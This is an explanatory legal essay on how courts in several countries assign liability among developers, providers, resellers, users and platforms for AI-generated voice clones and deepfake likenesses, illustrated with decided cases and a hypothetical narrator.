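# How courts assign responsibility for AI-generated impersonation and synthetic likeness

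## The parties a court can hold responsible and the rights it applies

A synthetic likeness is an AI-generated voice, face, body or persona that people take for a particular real person. Copied voices usually come from a voice clone, a model or setting that speaks any text in one person's voice. Both now take little skill to make. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, a 2024 study of such copies, describes a song with imitated vocals of the musicians Drake and The Weeknd that drew over fifteen million views on social media, and a fraud in which thieves copied the voices and images of a financial firm's staff and stole $25.6 million. It also cites an estimate that sexually explicit material made up 98 per cent of deepfake videos online in 2023, and that 99 per cent of the people shown were women.

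People whose voice or likeness was copied with AI have gone to court in China, Japan, Europe, India and the United States. Often they cannot identify the person who generated the copy, and several companies contributed to it. The judge must decide whether the law protects the claimant against the copy and which of the people and companies involved must remedy it.

### From a recording to an advertisement

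In a hypothetical case, a narrator named Mara Holt records a novel for an audiobook publisher under a contract that covers only that book. Two years later, the publisher sells the recordings to a software company. The publisher knows whose voice is on the files and can see from its own contract that Holt never agreed to anything involving AI.

The developer and the provider are often the same firm, but their roles are separate. The developer trains the generating model, typically on speech from many people, and may not know that Holt exists. The provider offers the generator to users as a service. In this example, the provider fits the developer's model to Holt's recordings and lists the result in its menu as "Warm Female 3". It knows whose recordings it used, keeps the voice on its own servers, and can delete it at any time. A reseller then buys access and builds the same voice into a video-editing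 app under its own brand. The reseller has never heard of Holt, and has a price list and perhaps a clause in which the provider promises that all rights are in order.

A company that sells food supplements hires a freelancer to make an advertisement. The freelancer is the user, the person who operates the generator and obtains the output. He picks the voice and types the script. The supplement company approves the advertisement and profits from it. One of them may have chosen the voice because it sounds like Holt, or neither may have noticed the resemblance. The last party is the platform, a service that hosts, streams or distributes content to the public. Its staff played no part in making the advertisement and will probably learn about Holt from her complaint, after listeners have begun asking her why she recommends the supplements.

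What each party knows and controls depends on how the tool is offered. Many services let the user upload a voice sample, so the user knows whose voice it is but the provider receives only an unnamed audio file. Face tools often work the same way, with the user supplying a photograph. A developer may instead publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify outside the developer's control. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German criminal law on sexual images of children, treats the manner of release as one factor in responsibility. A company that runs a hosted service can store users' requests and the resulting images and help users share them, while a developer that releases only the model cannot. By the same reasoning, only the company running a hosted service can cut off a user's access.

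In *Yin v Company A and Others*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided at first instance on 23 April 2024, a voice actor had recorded audio for Company A. According to a case summary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, Company A passed the audio to Company B, which turned it into a product that could read any text in the actor's voice. Company C bought that product and packaged it into its own software. The actor found the voice in dubbed videos on short-video platforms and traced it to Company C.

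What each party needs also depends on its distance from the recording. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) follows an AI revival of Qiao Renliang, a dead Chinese performer, as relatives, fans, platforms and commercial promoters became involved. Viewers needed a label saying the figure was synthetic. The family needed a record of who had authorised it and a workable way to have it removed, and the platform needed preserved evidence and some way to respond to re-uploads. An "AI-generated" label on Holt's advertisement would therefore tell viewers that the voice is synthetic, but the advertisement would still lack permission to use it.

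An AI system cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person, but some people still blame it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, including a fake kidnapping in which a fraudster cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos. About 36 per cent of the participants assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system could bear none and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company offering the system. Blame moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the affected verdicts, depending on the method of calculation. The participants were online volunteers reading short scenarios, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate. Still, such a shift would cost victims money, above all under the American rule of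 contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim with any share of the fault.

### The rights a claimant can invoke

Holt can rest her complaint on four kinds of law, and her choice affects whom she can reach.

Personality rights are civil-law rights in one's name, image, voice and dignity. Article 1019 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People’s Republic of China* (2020) forbids using information technology to falsify another person's image. It also forbids making, using or publicising the image without consent, unless a statute provides otherwise. Article 1023 extends the protection of the likeness to the voice, with the necessary adjustments. On its face, the ban on making a likeness covers a provider that builds a clone before any user has typed anything. Article 1019 also bars the copyright owner of a portrait from publishing it without the sitter's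 consent. If the same rule applied to sound, the publisher's ownership of the recordings would not let it license Holt's voice. The Code protects obscure people as well as famous ones, but only against a likeness by which others can identify them, a test that courts have had to adapt to synthetic voices. News reporting and some other uses in the public interest are exempt if they are reasonable.

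The right of publicity, recognised in the United States and Japan, is the right to control commercial use of one's identity. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a standard summary of US law, imposes liability on anyone who takes the commercial value of a person's identity by using their name, likeness or other marks of identity for trade without consent. Most American states recognise the right in some form, but the U.S. Copyright Office found that their laws differ considerably and that many cover only commercial uses. Such laws suit Holt, whose voice was used to sell pills, but do little for a private person whose acquaintances circulate a fabricated intimate image. In 2024 Tennessee went further and extended its statute to simulated voices and to unauthorised publication of any kind. In Japan the right rests on case law alone, separate from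 copyright and personal-information law, according to *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a technical study of cloned voice actors.

Data protection law governs how the recording is handled. Under Articles 1034 to 1038 of the Chinese Code, a company that processes information that can identify a person, including biometric information, generally needs that person's consent and must state its purpose. If it breaks the rules, the person can demand deletion. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation likewise requires a legal ground for processing personal data and gives people claims to erasure and compensation. Holt could use these rules more readily against the publisher and the provider, who handled her recordings, than against the freelancer, who only typed text into an app.

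General tort law, the law of civil wrongs, covers much of what remains. In China, the basic rule is Article 1165 of the Civil Code, under which anyone who infringes another's civil rights through fault is liable. American claimants can sue for defamation or, in most states, for "false light", meaning highly offensive publicity that the defendant knew was false or recklessly failed to check. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation law needs no new categories to reach the companies behind language models. A company would be liable if it published a defamatory statement with the required state of mind, typically at least negligence, or if a defective product design led to the publication.

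Copyright is of little use to Holt. It can protect a recording, which in her case the publisher probably owns, but not the voice itself.

### Orders to stop and orders to pay

An injunction is a court order to do or stop something, often backed by a penalty for each day of disobedience. Damages are money for a loss already suffered. Courts usually attach different conditions to the two, and much of the disagreement about AI companies comes from this difference. To have the voice taken down, Holt generally has to show that it infringes her right and that the defendant is using it. To get damages, she generally also has to show that the defendant acted knowingly or carelessly. An innocent reseller loses little by deleting a voice it had no right to sell, but damages would make it pay for an infringement it had no way of knowing about.

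Article 995 of the Chinese Civil Code entitles the victim of an infringement to demand that it stop and to demand an apology, with no limitation period on either demand. Article 997 lets a court intervene early if delay would cause irreparable harm. An apology must be proportionate to the act and its reach, and if the defendant refuses to apologize, the court can publish the judgment at the defendant's expense. None of these provisions mentions fault, which the general rule in Article 1165 requires.

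The Beijing Internet Court applied the distinction in *Yin*. It ordered Companies B and C to apologise, but did not need to order them to stop because they had already withdrawn their products. It found Companies A and B at fault for using the voice for AI processing without permission, and ordered them to pay 250,000 yuan together, of the 600,000 the actor had claimed. Company C did not have to pay because it had not known that the product was unauthorised, had bought it at a reasonable price and could reasonably assume that the rights were in order. Neither side appealed, according to CIPLawyer's *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024), so the judgment is final. The reseller in Holt's story is in the same position as Company C.

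New York is an important exception. Under section 51 of its Civil Rights Law (New York State Senate, *Action for injunction and for damages*), a person whose name, picture, likeness or voice is used for advertising or trade without written consent can obtain a court order to stop the use, as well as damages. Only exemplary damages, an extra sum meant to punish, require that the defendant "knowingly used" the identity. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, applied this rule in *Welch v. Mr. Christmas Inc* (1982). A maker of artificial Christmas trees had hired an actor for a television commercial, and a local distributor broadcast it after the actor's consent had run out. Nobody proved that the manufacturer knew of the broadcast, but the court upheld $1,000 in compensation because that claim did not require knowledge. It also left standing $15,000 in exemplary damages because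 the manufacturer had not properly preserved its objection to them. The manufacturer had urged its distributors to show the commercial as much as possible and had not tried to recall the prints. But on the court's reading, Holt could recover her losses from the supplement company even if nobody there had ever heard of her.

American law is less strict with those who only help. Courts have generally held helpers liable only if they knew of the unlawful use and substantially assisted it. Under a federal law proposed by the Copyright Office, even the distributor of a digital replica would be liable only if it actually knew that the replica showed a particular person and was unauthorised. Making a replica without distributing it would not create liability. The Chinese wording bans making a replica, so liability can arise before anyone distributes it.

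### Dividing the loss

Suppose Holt's loss is $100,000 and a court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the freelancer, 30 per cent to the supplement company and 10 per cent to the provider, which ignored a warning. Under proportionate liability, each pays its own share, so the provider owes $10,000. If the freelancer can't be found, Holt collects $40,000 from the other two and bears the remaining $60,000 herself. Under joint and several liability, Holt can collect the whole $100,000 from any one defendant. If she collects it from the provider, the provider has to recover $60,000 from the freelancer, if it can find him, and $30,000 from the supplement company.

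If the provider had instead done everything a careful company would do, it would owe nothing under fault liability, which applies only if the defendant was careless or acted knowingly. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, the provider's care would be no defence. The familiar model is liability for defective products. Under Articles 1202 and 1203 of the Chinese Code, the manufacturer is liable for damage that a defect causes, and the victim may claim from the seller instead. To rely on product liability, Holt would still have to persuade a court that a voice generator is a product and that it is defective because it readily imitates her.

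The rule for sharing liability depends on the country and on how the judge describes the facts. Article 178 of the Chinese Code, in the English text on the legal portal China Justice Observer, allows joint and several liability only where a statute or an agreement provides for it, and lets a defendant who overpays claim against the others. This liability covers defendants who commit a wrong together and anyone who aids the wrongdoer. Where defendants act separately and no single act would have caused the whole loss, each pays its own share. Some American states make a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it bears a majority of the fault. In Holt's case, only the freelancer meets that test, and she cannot find the freelancer.

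### Five answers

For some years, lawmakers have been extending responsibility to platforms as well as the people who create content. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counts laws, drafts and policies against online misinformation worldwide, a category that includes deepfakes but is much broader. The number aimed at platforms rose from 38 in 2019 to 219 by 2025, when 277 were aimed at content creators.

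Judges and litigants in likeness cases give five answers to who is responsible. The first is whoever makes or publishes the fake, which in Holt's case means the freelancer and the supplement company. The second is the platform that distributes the fake, subject to safe harbours for hosts and, in the United States, to Section 230. The third is that each company in the chain is liable for its own fault, as the Beijing court held in *Yin*. Fourth, some claimants argue that the provider is the maker of the output, because its system produced the voice and the user only asked for it. The fifth is that the provider must disable the function whether or not it was at fault, because it is the party able to prevent further fakes.

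## When a synthetic voice or face counts as a particular person

The claimant must show that the synthetic voice or face is hers before any of these five answers matters. This is easy when a fake video carries a politician's face and name, and the defendant will dispute something else. An unnamed voice is harder to tie to one person. If Mara Holt sues over "Warm Female 3", the provider can reply that many women sound like that, and that the listeners who asked her about the supplements were mistaken. A court that accepts this reply will dismiss the claim against every defendant without having to ask who built, sold or published the voice.

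### The Beijing test

A synthetic voice or face is recognisable if listeners or viewers connect it with one particular person. The Beijing Internet Court set out this test for voices in *Yin*. It reasoned that a human voice is recognisable if people who have heard it repeatedly or over a long time can identify the speaker from its characteristics. It considered a synthetic voice recognisable if the general public, or the public in the relevant field, can link it to the human speaker by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style.

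Timbre is the quality of a voice that lets a listener tell two people apart even when they speak the same sentence at the same pitch. Intonation is the rise and fall of speech, and pronunciation style covers habits such as clipping the ends of words. A synthetic voice does not have to match the original exactly on any of these points, as long as people connect it with the original speaker. The claimant can also rely on recognition by the smaller of the two publics. For Holt, that might mean audiobook producers and regular listeners, who would know her voice even if most people had never heard her name.

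*Yin* was an easy case in which to announce this test because nobody disputed whose voice it was. The defendant admitted that it had trained its product only on the actor's recordings, according to Marks & Clerk, an intellectual-property law firm that has compared the Chinese voice judgments.

### "Meng Shuai" and the stricter public

Eight months later, in December 2024, the Chengdu Railway Transport No. 1 Primary Court considered a case in which the defendant denied cloning anyone's voice. A professional voice actor believed that "Meng Shuai", a voice in the company's Super Voice App, was his own. He had steady clients in advertising, audiobooks and corporate video, but he was not famous. He demanded that the company stop using the voice and compensate him. The company replied that it had synthesised a new voice from open-source or licensed recordings, and that ordinary users would not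 think of the plaintiff when they heard it.

The judges listened to the samples in court, acknowledged that they were similar, and dismissed every claim. They held that neither voice was distinctive enough for the general public to connect the product with the actor or to mistake where it came from. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The actor's four voiceprint reports put the similarity between his voice and "Meng Shuai" at 88.32 to 95.35 per cent, while the company's two put it at 65.36 and 63.46 per cent. The court did not accept the reports as proof. Marks & Clerk criticise that decision, arguing that human voices have unique and stable features and that courts typically treat voiceprint analysis as objective.

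The figures are weaker evidence than they look, though. Comparison software typically turns each recording into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are, so the score is a measure of similarity, not the probability that both recordings come from the same speaker. It varies with the software and the samples, which may be why the two sides' figures were at least 23 points apart. Before treating 90 per cent as a match, a judge would need to know how often two unrelated men score that high. If one man in a thousand would score that high against "Meng Shuai", so would about twenty of 20,000 male narrators, and any of them might come across the app and sue. An independent expert could estimate the rate by testing the voice against many other speakers.

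Even a reliable score would not settle recognisability, which depends on what people hear. The result probably depended more on whose recognition counted. The Beijing court was willing to consider recognition by people in the relevant field, while the Chengdu court required recognition by the general public. Marks & Clerk read the Chengdu standard as requiring celebrity-level fame, and report the criticism that it would leave other voice actors unable to protect the commercial value of their voices. The criticism is strong, because a producer who used to hire an actor may now be able to get something close to his voice from an app, and the actor loses that work whether or not strangers could name him.

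A strict test has some merit because colleagues and regular clients can recognise almost any voice they work with. A court that relied on them alone might give every professional a claim against anyone who sounds similar. But the Code does not require fame to protect a face, and largely the same rules apply to voices. A judge could address the risk of such claims by asking for evidence from several independent listeners in the trade who had not been told whose voice to expect.

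The Chengdu court added that, without proof of infringement, the actor had to tolerate similar voices "within reasonable limits", but it did not define those limits. Some duty of this kind is hard to avoid, because two people can naturally sound alike and both are entitled to record advertisements. That reason does not justify a company copying someone's voice. Whether the actor had to tolerate "Meng Shuai" therefore depended on where the voice had come from, and the court did not make the company disclose which recordings it had used.

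In June 2025 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, chose *Yin* as one of its "typical cases" on the infringement of personality rights through networks and information technology. Typical cases show judges what reasoning the highest court approves of, but they are not binding, and the choice leaves the Chengdu judgment in place. It does suggest that the broader Beijing test is more likely to prevail. It gives less guidance on how to treat a company that denies everything, because the defendant in *Yin* did not.

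### When the tool removes the face

Some tools remove the feature by which people would recognise the claimant. On 20 June 2024, the Beijing Internet Court decided such a case, brought by two models, Liao and Wu, who make short videos about traditional Chinese aesthetics. Global Times' *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information* (2024) reports that the operator of a face-swapping app took their videos without permission and hired a technology company to replace their faces with other people's. The operator then uploaded the altered videos as templates that users could pay to use.

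The models' claim to portrait rights failed. The court held that a portrait must show an external image that can identify a specific person, and that a certain range of the public must be able to recognise that person. The templates did not meet this standard, although they still contained the models' makeup, clothing and hairstyles, along with the lighting and camera changes. Sun Mingxi, one of the judges, told Global Times that the company had made money from these elements and that using them without consent exploited other people's labour. But the people entitled to them would have to base a claim on that labour or on competitive interests rather than portrait rights.

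The models' personal-information claim succeeded because making the templates involved collecting, analysing and using their personal information. Face-swapping software typically has to find the face in each frame and follow its position and expression so that the new face moves the same way. The court held the app's operator liable even though it had given this work to a contractor, and ordered it to apologise and compensate the models for mental and economic losses. The first-instance judgment was still open to appeal when the court announced it.

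The two people involved in a face swap have different claims. The person whose face is added is still recognisable and can sue over the finished video. The person whose face is removed may have no claim to the image, but she can object to what the company did with her footage, even if no viewer would recognise her. A company that builds a library of templates therefore needs consent from the people in its source videos, however thoroughly it disguises them. The same reasoning would help a performer in a sexual video whose face a provider had replaced with another woman's. If users upload the footage themselves, the provider can at least argue that it did not choose whose information to process, a point that did not arise in Liao's case.

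The same reasoning applies to voices. Suppose a developer trained on Holt's recordings and blended them with others until nobody could recognize her voice. The result would not be a synthetic likeness of her, but the developer would still have processed her voice without consent. The Chengdu actor might have had this kind of claim if he could have proved his recordings were in the training data.

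### Kenjiro Tsuda and the "Nanami" account

In Japan, the courts had not decided whether a voice was protected. The leading judgment on publicity rights is the Supreme Court's *Pink Lady* decision of 2 February 2012, which rejected a pop duo's claim over photographs of them in a magazine article about losing weight by dancing to their songs. The court described a person's name, likeness "and the like" as symbols of personality, and held that using them infringes publicity rights only when it is done solely to exploit their power to attract customers. Typical examples are selling the likeness as a product, putting it on goods to set them apart, and using it in advertising.

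Whether "and the like" included voices was still unsettled. Japan's Ministry of Justice discussed the question in a background paper, *パブリシティ権や肖像権等の法的論点に関する判例、学説等について*. In August 2026 an expert panel under the ministry concluded that voices should have the same protection as portraits, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice* (2026).

Nippairen's *声優・実演家のためのやさしい解説ドキュメント* (2026), a guide to the panel's draft that the performers' union wrote for its members, explains that an AI voice need not be identical to any recording to count as a particular person's. Voice quality and manner of speaking matter, but so do the name of the actor or a role, the pictures and the text of the post, if together they show who is meant. This is wider than the Beijing formula, which refers only to features of the sound. The guide also warns that unauthorised use is not automatically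 illegal, because its purpose, its context and the seriousness of the harm matter too.

Kenjiro Tsuda's case shows why the context in which a voice appears matters. Tsuda is a voice actor known for his deep voice and for playing Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Between July 2024 and September 2025, an anonymous TikTok account called "Nanami" posted 188 videos about urban legends, the occult and conspiracy theories, narrated in a voice much like his. Tech Times UK's *Jujutsu Kaisen Star's Voice Allegedly Cloned for 188 TikTok Videos* (2026) gives the account more than 210,000 followers and an average of about 1.47 million views per video. The account's profile picture reportedly resembled a character Tsuda had voiced, and viewers often remarked that the narrator sounded like him. Tsuda's lawyers estimated the account's income at 500,000 to 750,000 yen a month.

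Tsuda sued in the Tokyo District Court in November 2025 to have the videos taken down. He relied on his publicity rights and the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, arguing that the account's operator meant viewers to mistake the voice for his.

The defendant was the company that operates TikTok, though some English-language coverage leaves this unclear. The Associated Press' *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026) describes Tsuda's accusations against the anonymous account holder, then reports what "the defendant" argued without naming it. But Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* identified the app's operator as the defendant in May 2026. So did TBS News Dig's *【速報】声が「パブリシティ権」の保護対象と認める判決* (2026), a Japanese broadcaster's report on the day of the judgment. Amber V's *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning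 dismissed* (2026) also attributes the defendant's arguments to TikTok's side, which called the narration a "generic male voice" and pointed to an outside website where the uploader had said the AI learned from a friend's voice.

In the court's judgment of 30 September 2026, Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi called the human voice a symbol of individual personality, like a portrait. This applies the reasoning of *Pink Lady* to sound. On that basis, the court became the first in Japan to recognise that using a performer's voice without permission, with the obvious aim of exploiting its commercial appeal, can infringe publicity rights.

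Tsuda nevertheless lost. The account was gone by May, and TikTok said it no longer held the data. The court refused to order the deletion of videos that were no longer there, and it did not require TikTok to do or pay anything. Takashi Hirano, one of Tsuda's lawyers, said the result made both sides look like winners. The judgment is a first-instance ruling and was open to appeal when the court gave it.

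News reports differ on whether the court found that the "Nanami" videos had infringed Tsuda's rights. The Associated Press, which saw a court document, quotes the judge in words that could mean they had. Tech Times UK reports that the court left the question open. The Associated Press is the stronger source, but the Tech Times UK account fits the outcome better, since a court that dismisses a claim because there is nothing to delete need not decide whether the videos were unlawful. KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却* (2026) reports a general rule that a voice can qualify if it has the power to attract customers. The next claimant can cite that rule, but cannot safely rely on the judgment as a finding that a voice like the narrator's is close enough.

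### The singer who imitated Bette Midler

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, decided on 22 June 1988, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that someone can infringe a person's rights in her voice without using any recording of her. Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the singer Bette Midler for a television commercial, but her manager refused. The agency had a licence for the song, so it hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Several people who heard the commercial thought the singer was Midler.

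A lower court had ruled for Ford and the agency without a trial, but the appeal judges reversed that decision. They held that a seller commits a wrong under California law by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later ordered the agency to pay Midler $400,000, and an appeals court upheld the award.

The backing singer used her own voice, but that did not protect the agency from liability, because it had set out to copy Midler. By the same reasoning, TikTok's point about the friend would not be a complete answer, because it would matter why the uploader chose that friend. The account's name and picture suggest a reason. But *Midler* protects only widely known voices, so it is of little use to Holt or the Chengdu actor. New York's statute, which two voice actors relied on against the voice-generator company Lovo, does not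 require a voice to be widely known.

### Who should prove what went into the model

Neither the Chengdu actor nor Tsuda could check what had been used to make the voice he was complaining about. The actor had only the company's word that its recordings were open-source or licensed, and Tsuda had only an uploader's remark on a website. Civil courts normally expect the person who makes a claim to prove it, which raises the question of whether that is fair when the other side holds all the records.

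Critics of the Chengdu judgment think the court should have made the company produce evidence about its training material. Marks & Clerk points to security requirements for generative AI services that China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued on 29 February 2024, ten months before the ruling. Under these, companies are supposed to identify infringement risks in their material before they train on it, so a company that has complied should have evidence to show a judge. Other critics complain that the court let the company plead technical confidentiality and so did not require it to prove anything.

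Companies have reasonable objections to carrying the whole burden. A developer that trained on thousands of hours of unlabelled speech may be unable to prove that the recordings don't include a particular man's voice. A reseller, or a provider that built on someone else's open-weight model, may never have seen the recordings. And if similarity alone shifted the burden, each of the twenty narrators in the earlier example could demand to inspect the company's files. Confidentiality is a weaker objection, since a judge can examine a contract or a list of recordings without making it public.

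A dispute over a single voice in a menu avoids much of the difficulty. "Meng Shuai" was a product with a name and a constant sound, and somebody at the company must have chosen the speaker, or mixture of speakers, behind it. The company could have shown its agreement with that speaker, or a record of how it made the mixture, without accounting for everything else in its training data.

A court could therefore shift the burden in stages. The claimant would first show that people in the trade take the synthetic voice for his, and that the company could have obtained his recordings. A working narrator with published audiobooks can easily show the second point. The company would then have to show where the voice came from. If it refused without good reason, the judge could accept the claimant's account. Chinese judges already have this power under Article 95 of the Supreme People's Court's rules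 on evidence in civil cases, which lets a court accept a party's claims about evidence that the opponent controls and withholds without justification. Copyright judges reason similarly when they infer copying from access to a work and a close resemblance to it.

Under Article 69 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, a company whose handling of personal information has harmed someone must pay compensation unless it proves that it was not at fault. But the claimant must first show that the company handled his information, and the Chengdu actor could not show this without the training records.

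Disclosure would sometimes help the defendant. If the Chengdu company had produced a contract with another man who naturally sounds like the plaintiff, the claim should have failed, even at 95 per cent similarity, unless the company had picked him for the resemblance, as Ford's agency picked its singer. If the company could not name any speaker, the court would have had good reason to doubt its account.

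The staged approach would have helped Tsuda less, because the uploader made the voice and TikTok had no training records to hand over. A court could ask TikTok for whatever it knew about the account holder, but a claimant who can reach only the platform may have to prove his case from the sound of the voice, the name and picture on the account, and comments from viewers who thought they recognised him. This evidence disappears with the account, so he needs to save copies before he complains.

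## The view that the person who makes or publishes the fake must answer for it

Tsuda sued TikTok, and the person behind the "Nanami" account stayed anonymous. People who hold this view think that person was the right defendant, because somebody chose which voice to copy, wrote what it would say and published the result. The law already has rules against defamation, harassment and fraud, and those rules do not depend on the equipment the wrongdoer used.

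### Why blame the user

Companies that sell generators have an interest in this argument. xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok, has defended itself over sexual images of real people by saying that users use Grok "as a tool", but this did not persuade a court in Amsterdam. People without that commercial interest make much the same argument. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology-policy site Techdirt, has long defended Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for information provided by someone else. He argues that it puts liability on whoever actually broke the law.

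The best reason for this view is that the user knows things the provider does not. Suppose a man uploads a minute of a woman's speech to a voice-cloning service and types a sentence for the clone to read. He knows whether she agreed and how he plans to use the recording. The provider cannot tell whether she is a client who agreed or a former wife who did not, and a sentence asking for money could be meant for a radio play or a fraud. The man can also prevent the harm simply by not cloning her voice, while the provider would have to check consent for every voice or turn customers away.

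Many of those customers have good reasons to clone a voice. Some are losing their own through illness, and others are narrators or dubbing studios working under licence. A similar problem arose in American copyright law when film studios sued Sony because people taped films on its video recorders. In 1984 the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that Sony was not liable, since the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses. That rule does not bind a court in a voice case, but the same concern applies, because a seller that has to pay for every misuse may stop selling to everybody.

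The comparison has two weak points. First, the same court held in 2005 that a company that promotes its product as a means of infringing copyright is liable for its customers' infringement, so the argument protects only a seller that has not encouraged the misuse. Second, a hosted generator carries out each request on the provider's computers, whereas Sony had no access to a video recorder once it was in a customer's home.

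The other main argument is that making providers liable would suppress lawful speech. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, labelled as parody and narrated by a clone of her voice. California soon passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of it because it restricted too much protected speech. Kohls could defend his parody in court. A provider facing damages for such a clip would have little reason to do so for one subscriber, and it would cost less to refuse all requests involving politicians. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, raised a related objection in 2025 to the revised NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress that would cover some tools for making replicas as well as the replicas themselves. It feared that the bill would give rights holders a veto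 over new technology. The bill is aimed at products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas, which answers part of the objection, but a cautious company might still not want to risk a lawsuit over whether its product was covered.

### Cheng v. Sun

The clearest case for this view comes from a WeChat group for people interested in photography. Sun, a member, used AI software to turn the profile picture of another member, Cheng, into a sexualised anime-style picture of her, which he posted to the group. She repeatedly asked him to stop, but he made more pictures, some with her body distorted, and sent them to her privately.

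The Beijing Internet Court held Sun liable for both the post and the private messages, on separate grounds, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*. The post infringed Cheng's portrait rights because the other members could recognize her from the picture and the surrounding conversation. It also infringed her right to reputation because it set off demeaning talk about her. The private messages went only to Cheng and could not lower anyone's opinion of her, but they humiliated her and so infringed her general personality rights, which protect dignity.

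The court ordered him to apologise publicly and compensate her for emotional distress. Neither side appealed, so the first-instance judgment is final. The court published the case in September 2025 as one of eight examples of how it handles AI disputes, but did not give the amount of compensation or the date of judgment.

Sun's liability is straightforward because he chose the woman, knew she objected and carried on. But Cheng sued only him, so the court did not have to consider whether the company behind the software should have done anything differently. Likewise, the rulings in Berlin and Australia establish that the user is liable but leave open whether anyone else is.

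### The German voice of Bruce Willis

On 20 August 2025 a Berlin regional court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for narrating two videos with an AI imitation of a dubbing actor's voice (LG Berlin II, 2025). The published judgment doesn't name the actor, but *Lehmann v. YouTube* (2024), a case note by the law firm CMS, identifies him as Manfred Lehmann. The note's title wrongly suggests that he sued the platform. heise's *Personal rights* identifies him as the German voice of Bruce Willis.

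The YouTuber had 190,000 subscribers. His videos mocked the German government of the time and ended by sending viewers to his online shop, whose stock included "woke zero" T-shirts. After a letter from Lehmann's lawyer in September 2023, the YouTuber promised not to use the voice again, so the lawsuit was only about money.

He argued in part that the AI software had suggested the voice and that he had picked it because it sounded heroic. He had also paid for it and believed this gave him the right to use it. The court held the purchase irrelevant because nobody had shown that Lehmann had ever allowed the provider to make the clone or pass it on. The judges relied on a 1989 Hamburg decision about an impersonator who had copied a dead comedian, and saw no reason to treat an AI imitation differently. They found that a considerable part of the audience would think Lehmann had recorded the commentary,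 and some comments under the videos named him.

The satire defence failed too. The court accepted that the videos had satirical content, but their target was the government, and the YouTuber used Lehmann's voice to attract viewers and, through them, customers for the shop. He could still ridicule ministers in another voice. This reasoning leaves room for a clip such as Kohls's, which used Harris's voice to make fun of Harris, and it weakens the claim that liability for cloned voices must suppress satire. However, a judge who has heard both sides can draw that distinction more easily than a provider can when a request arrives.

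The payment was for unjust enrichment. Under German law, someone who gains something at another person's expense without legal grounds must return it or pay its value. The use of a voice cannot be returned, so the court asked what licence fee reasonable parties would have agreed, regardless of whether Lehmann would have agreed to one. An agent who had found him work for years testified that he was the most-booked advertising voice in Germany, and that his fees for advertisements with pictures started at about €1,800 for limited use. Given the channel's size and the lack of any time limit, the court considered €2,000 per video reasonable. It could not award more because Lehmann had not asked for more. It added €1,155.80 for his lawyer's work before the lawsuit, with interest, and ordered the YouTuber to pay the costs of the case.

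A claim of this kind does not depend on fault, so it is easy to bring against a user who says he did not know whose voice it was. The court considered fault only for the lawyer's fees, and found that the YouTuber could have recognised that using the voice was unlawful. The claim is a weak deterrent, though, because a user who is caught pays roughly what a lawful customer would have paid, plus legal costs, and many users are never caught.

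The YouTuber's account of the software also casts doubt on the claim that the user chooses the victim. If the software really did offer him an unlabelled clone of Lehmann, the provider had already chosen the victim. The judges described the resemblance as deliberately created, but they did not have to decide whether he or the provider had created it. Lehmann did not sue the provider. In May 2026, CMS still listed the case as a judgment for Lehmann and mentioned no appeal, though this does not establish that the judgment is final.

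### The regulator against Anthony Rotondo

In Australia, the claimant was a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which handles complaints about intimate images posted without consent. In *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*, the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo on 26 September 2025 to pay civil penalties of A$343,500 plus costs. He had posted twelve sexual deepfakes of six people living in Australia between November 2022 and May 2023. Rotondo, who had no lawyer, admitted the breaches. The case was the first to result in a civil penalty under the Online Safety Act.

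On 5 May 2023 the regulator ordered him to remove the images of two of the six and to post no more of them. He replied that he did not live in Australia and that the notice meant nothing to him. He then posted six more deepfakes, some to retaliate against people involved in issuing the notice. Justice Longbottom ordered him to pay A$15,000 for each of five earlier posts, A$18,500 for the sixth, and A$35,000 for each post made after the notice. The judge added A$20,000 for ignoring the removal notice and another A$20,000 for ignoring an accompanying direction. The money goes to the state, so the six people would have to bring their own claims for compensation.

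The penalties fit the view that the person who posts a fake should answer for it, since Rotondo clearly knew the rules after 5 May. His conduct also shows that removing a fake can depend on the cooperation of the person who posted it. The first two images stayed online for almost a year. He began to help only after Queensland police arrested him on unrelated matters while he was on holiday in Australia, and the judge accepted that the images would probably never have come down without his help. He had posted them on MrDeepFakes.com, which has since shut down, according to eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*.

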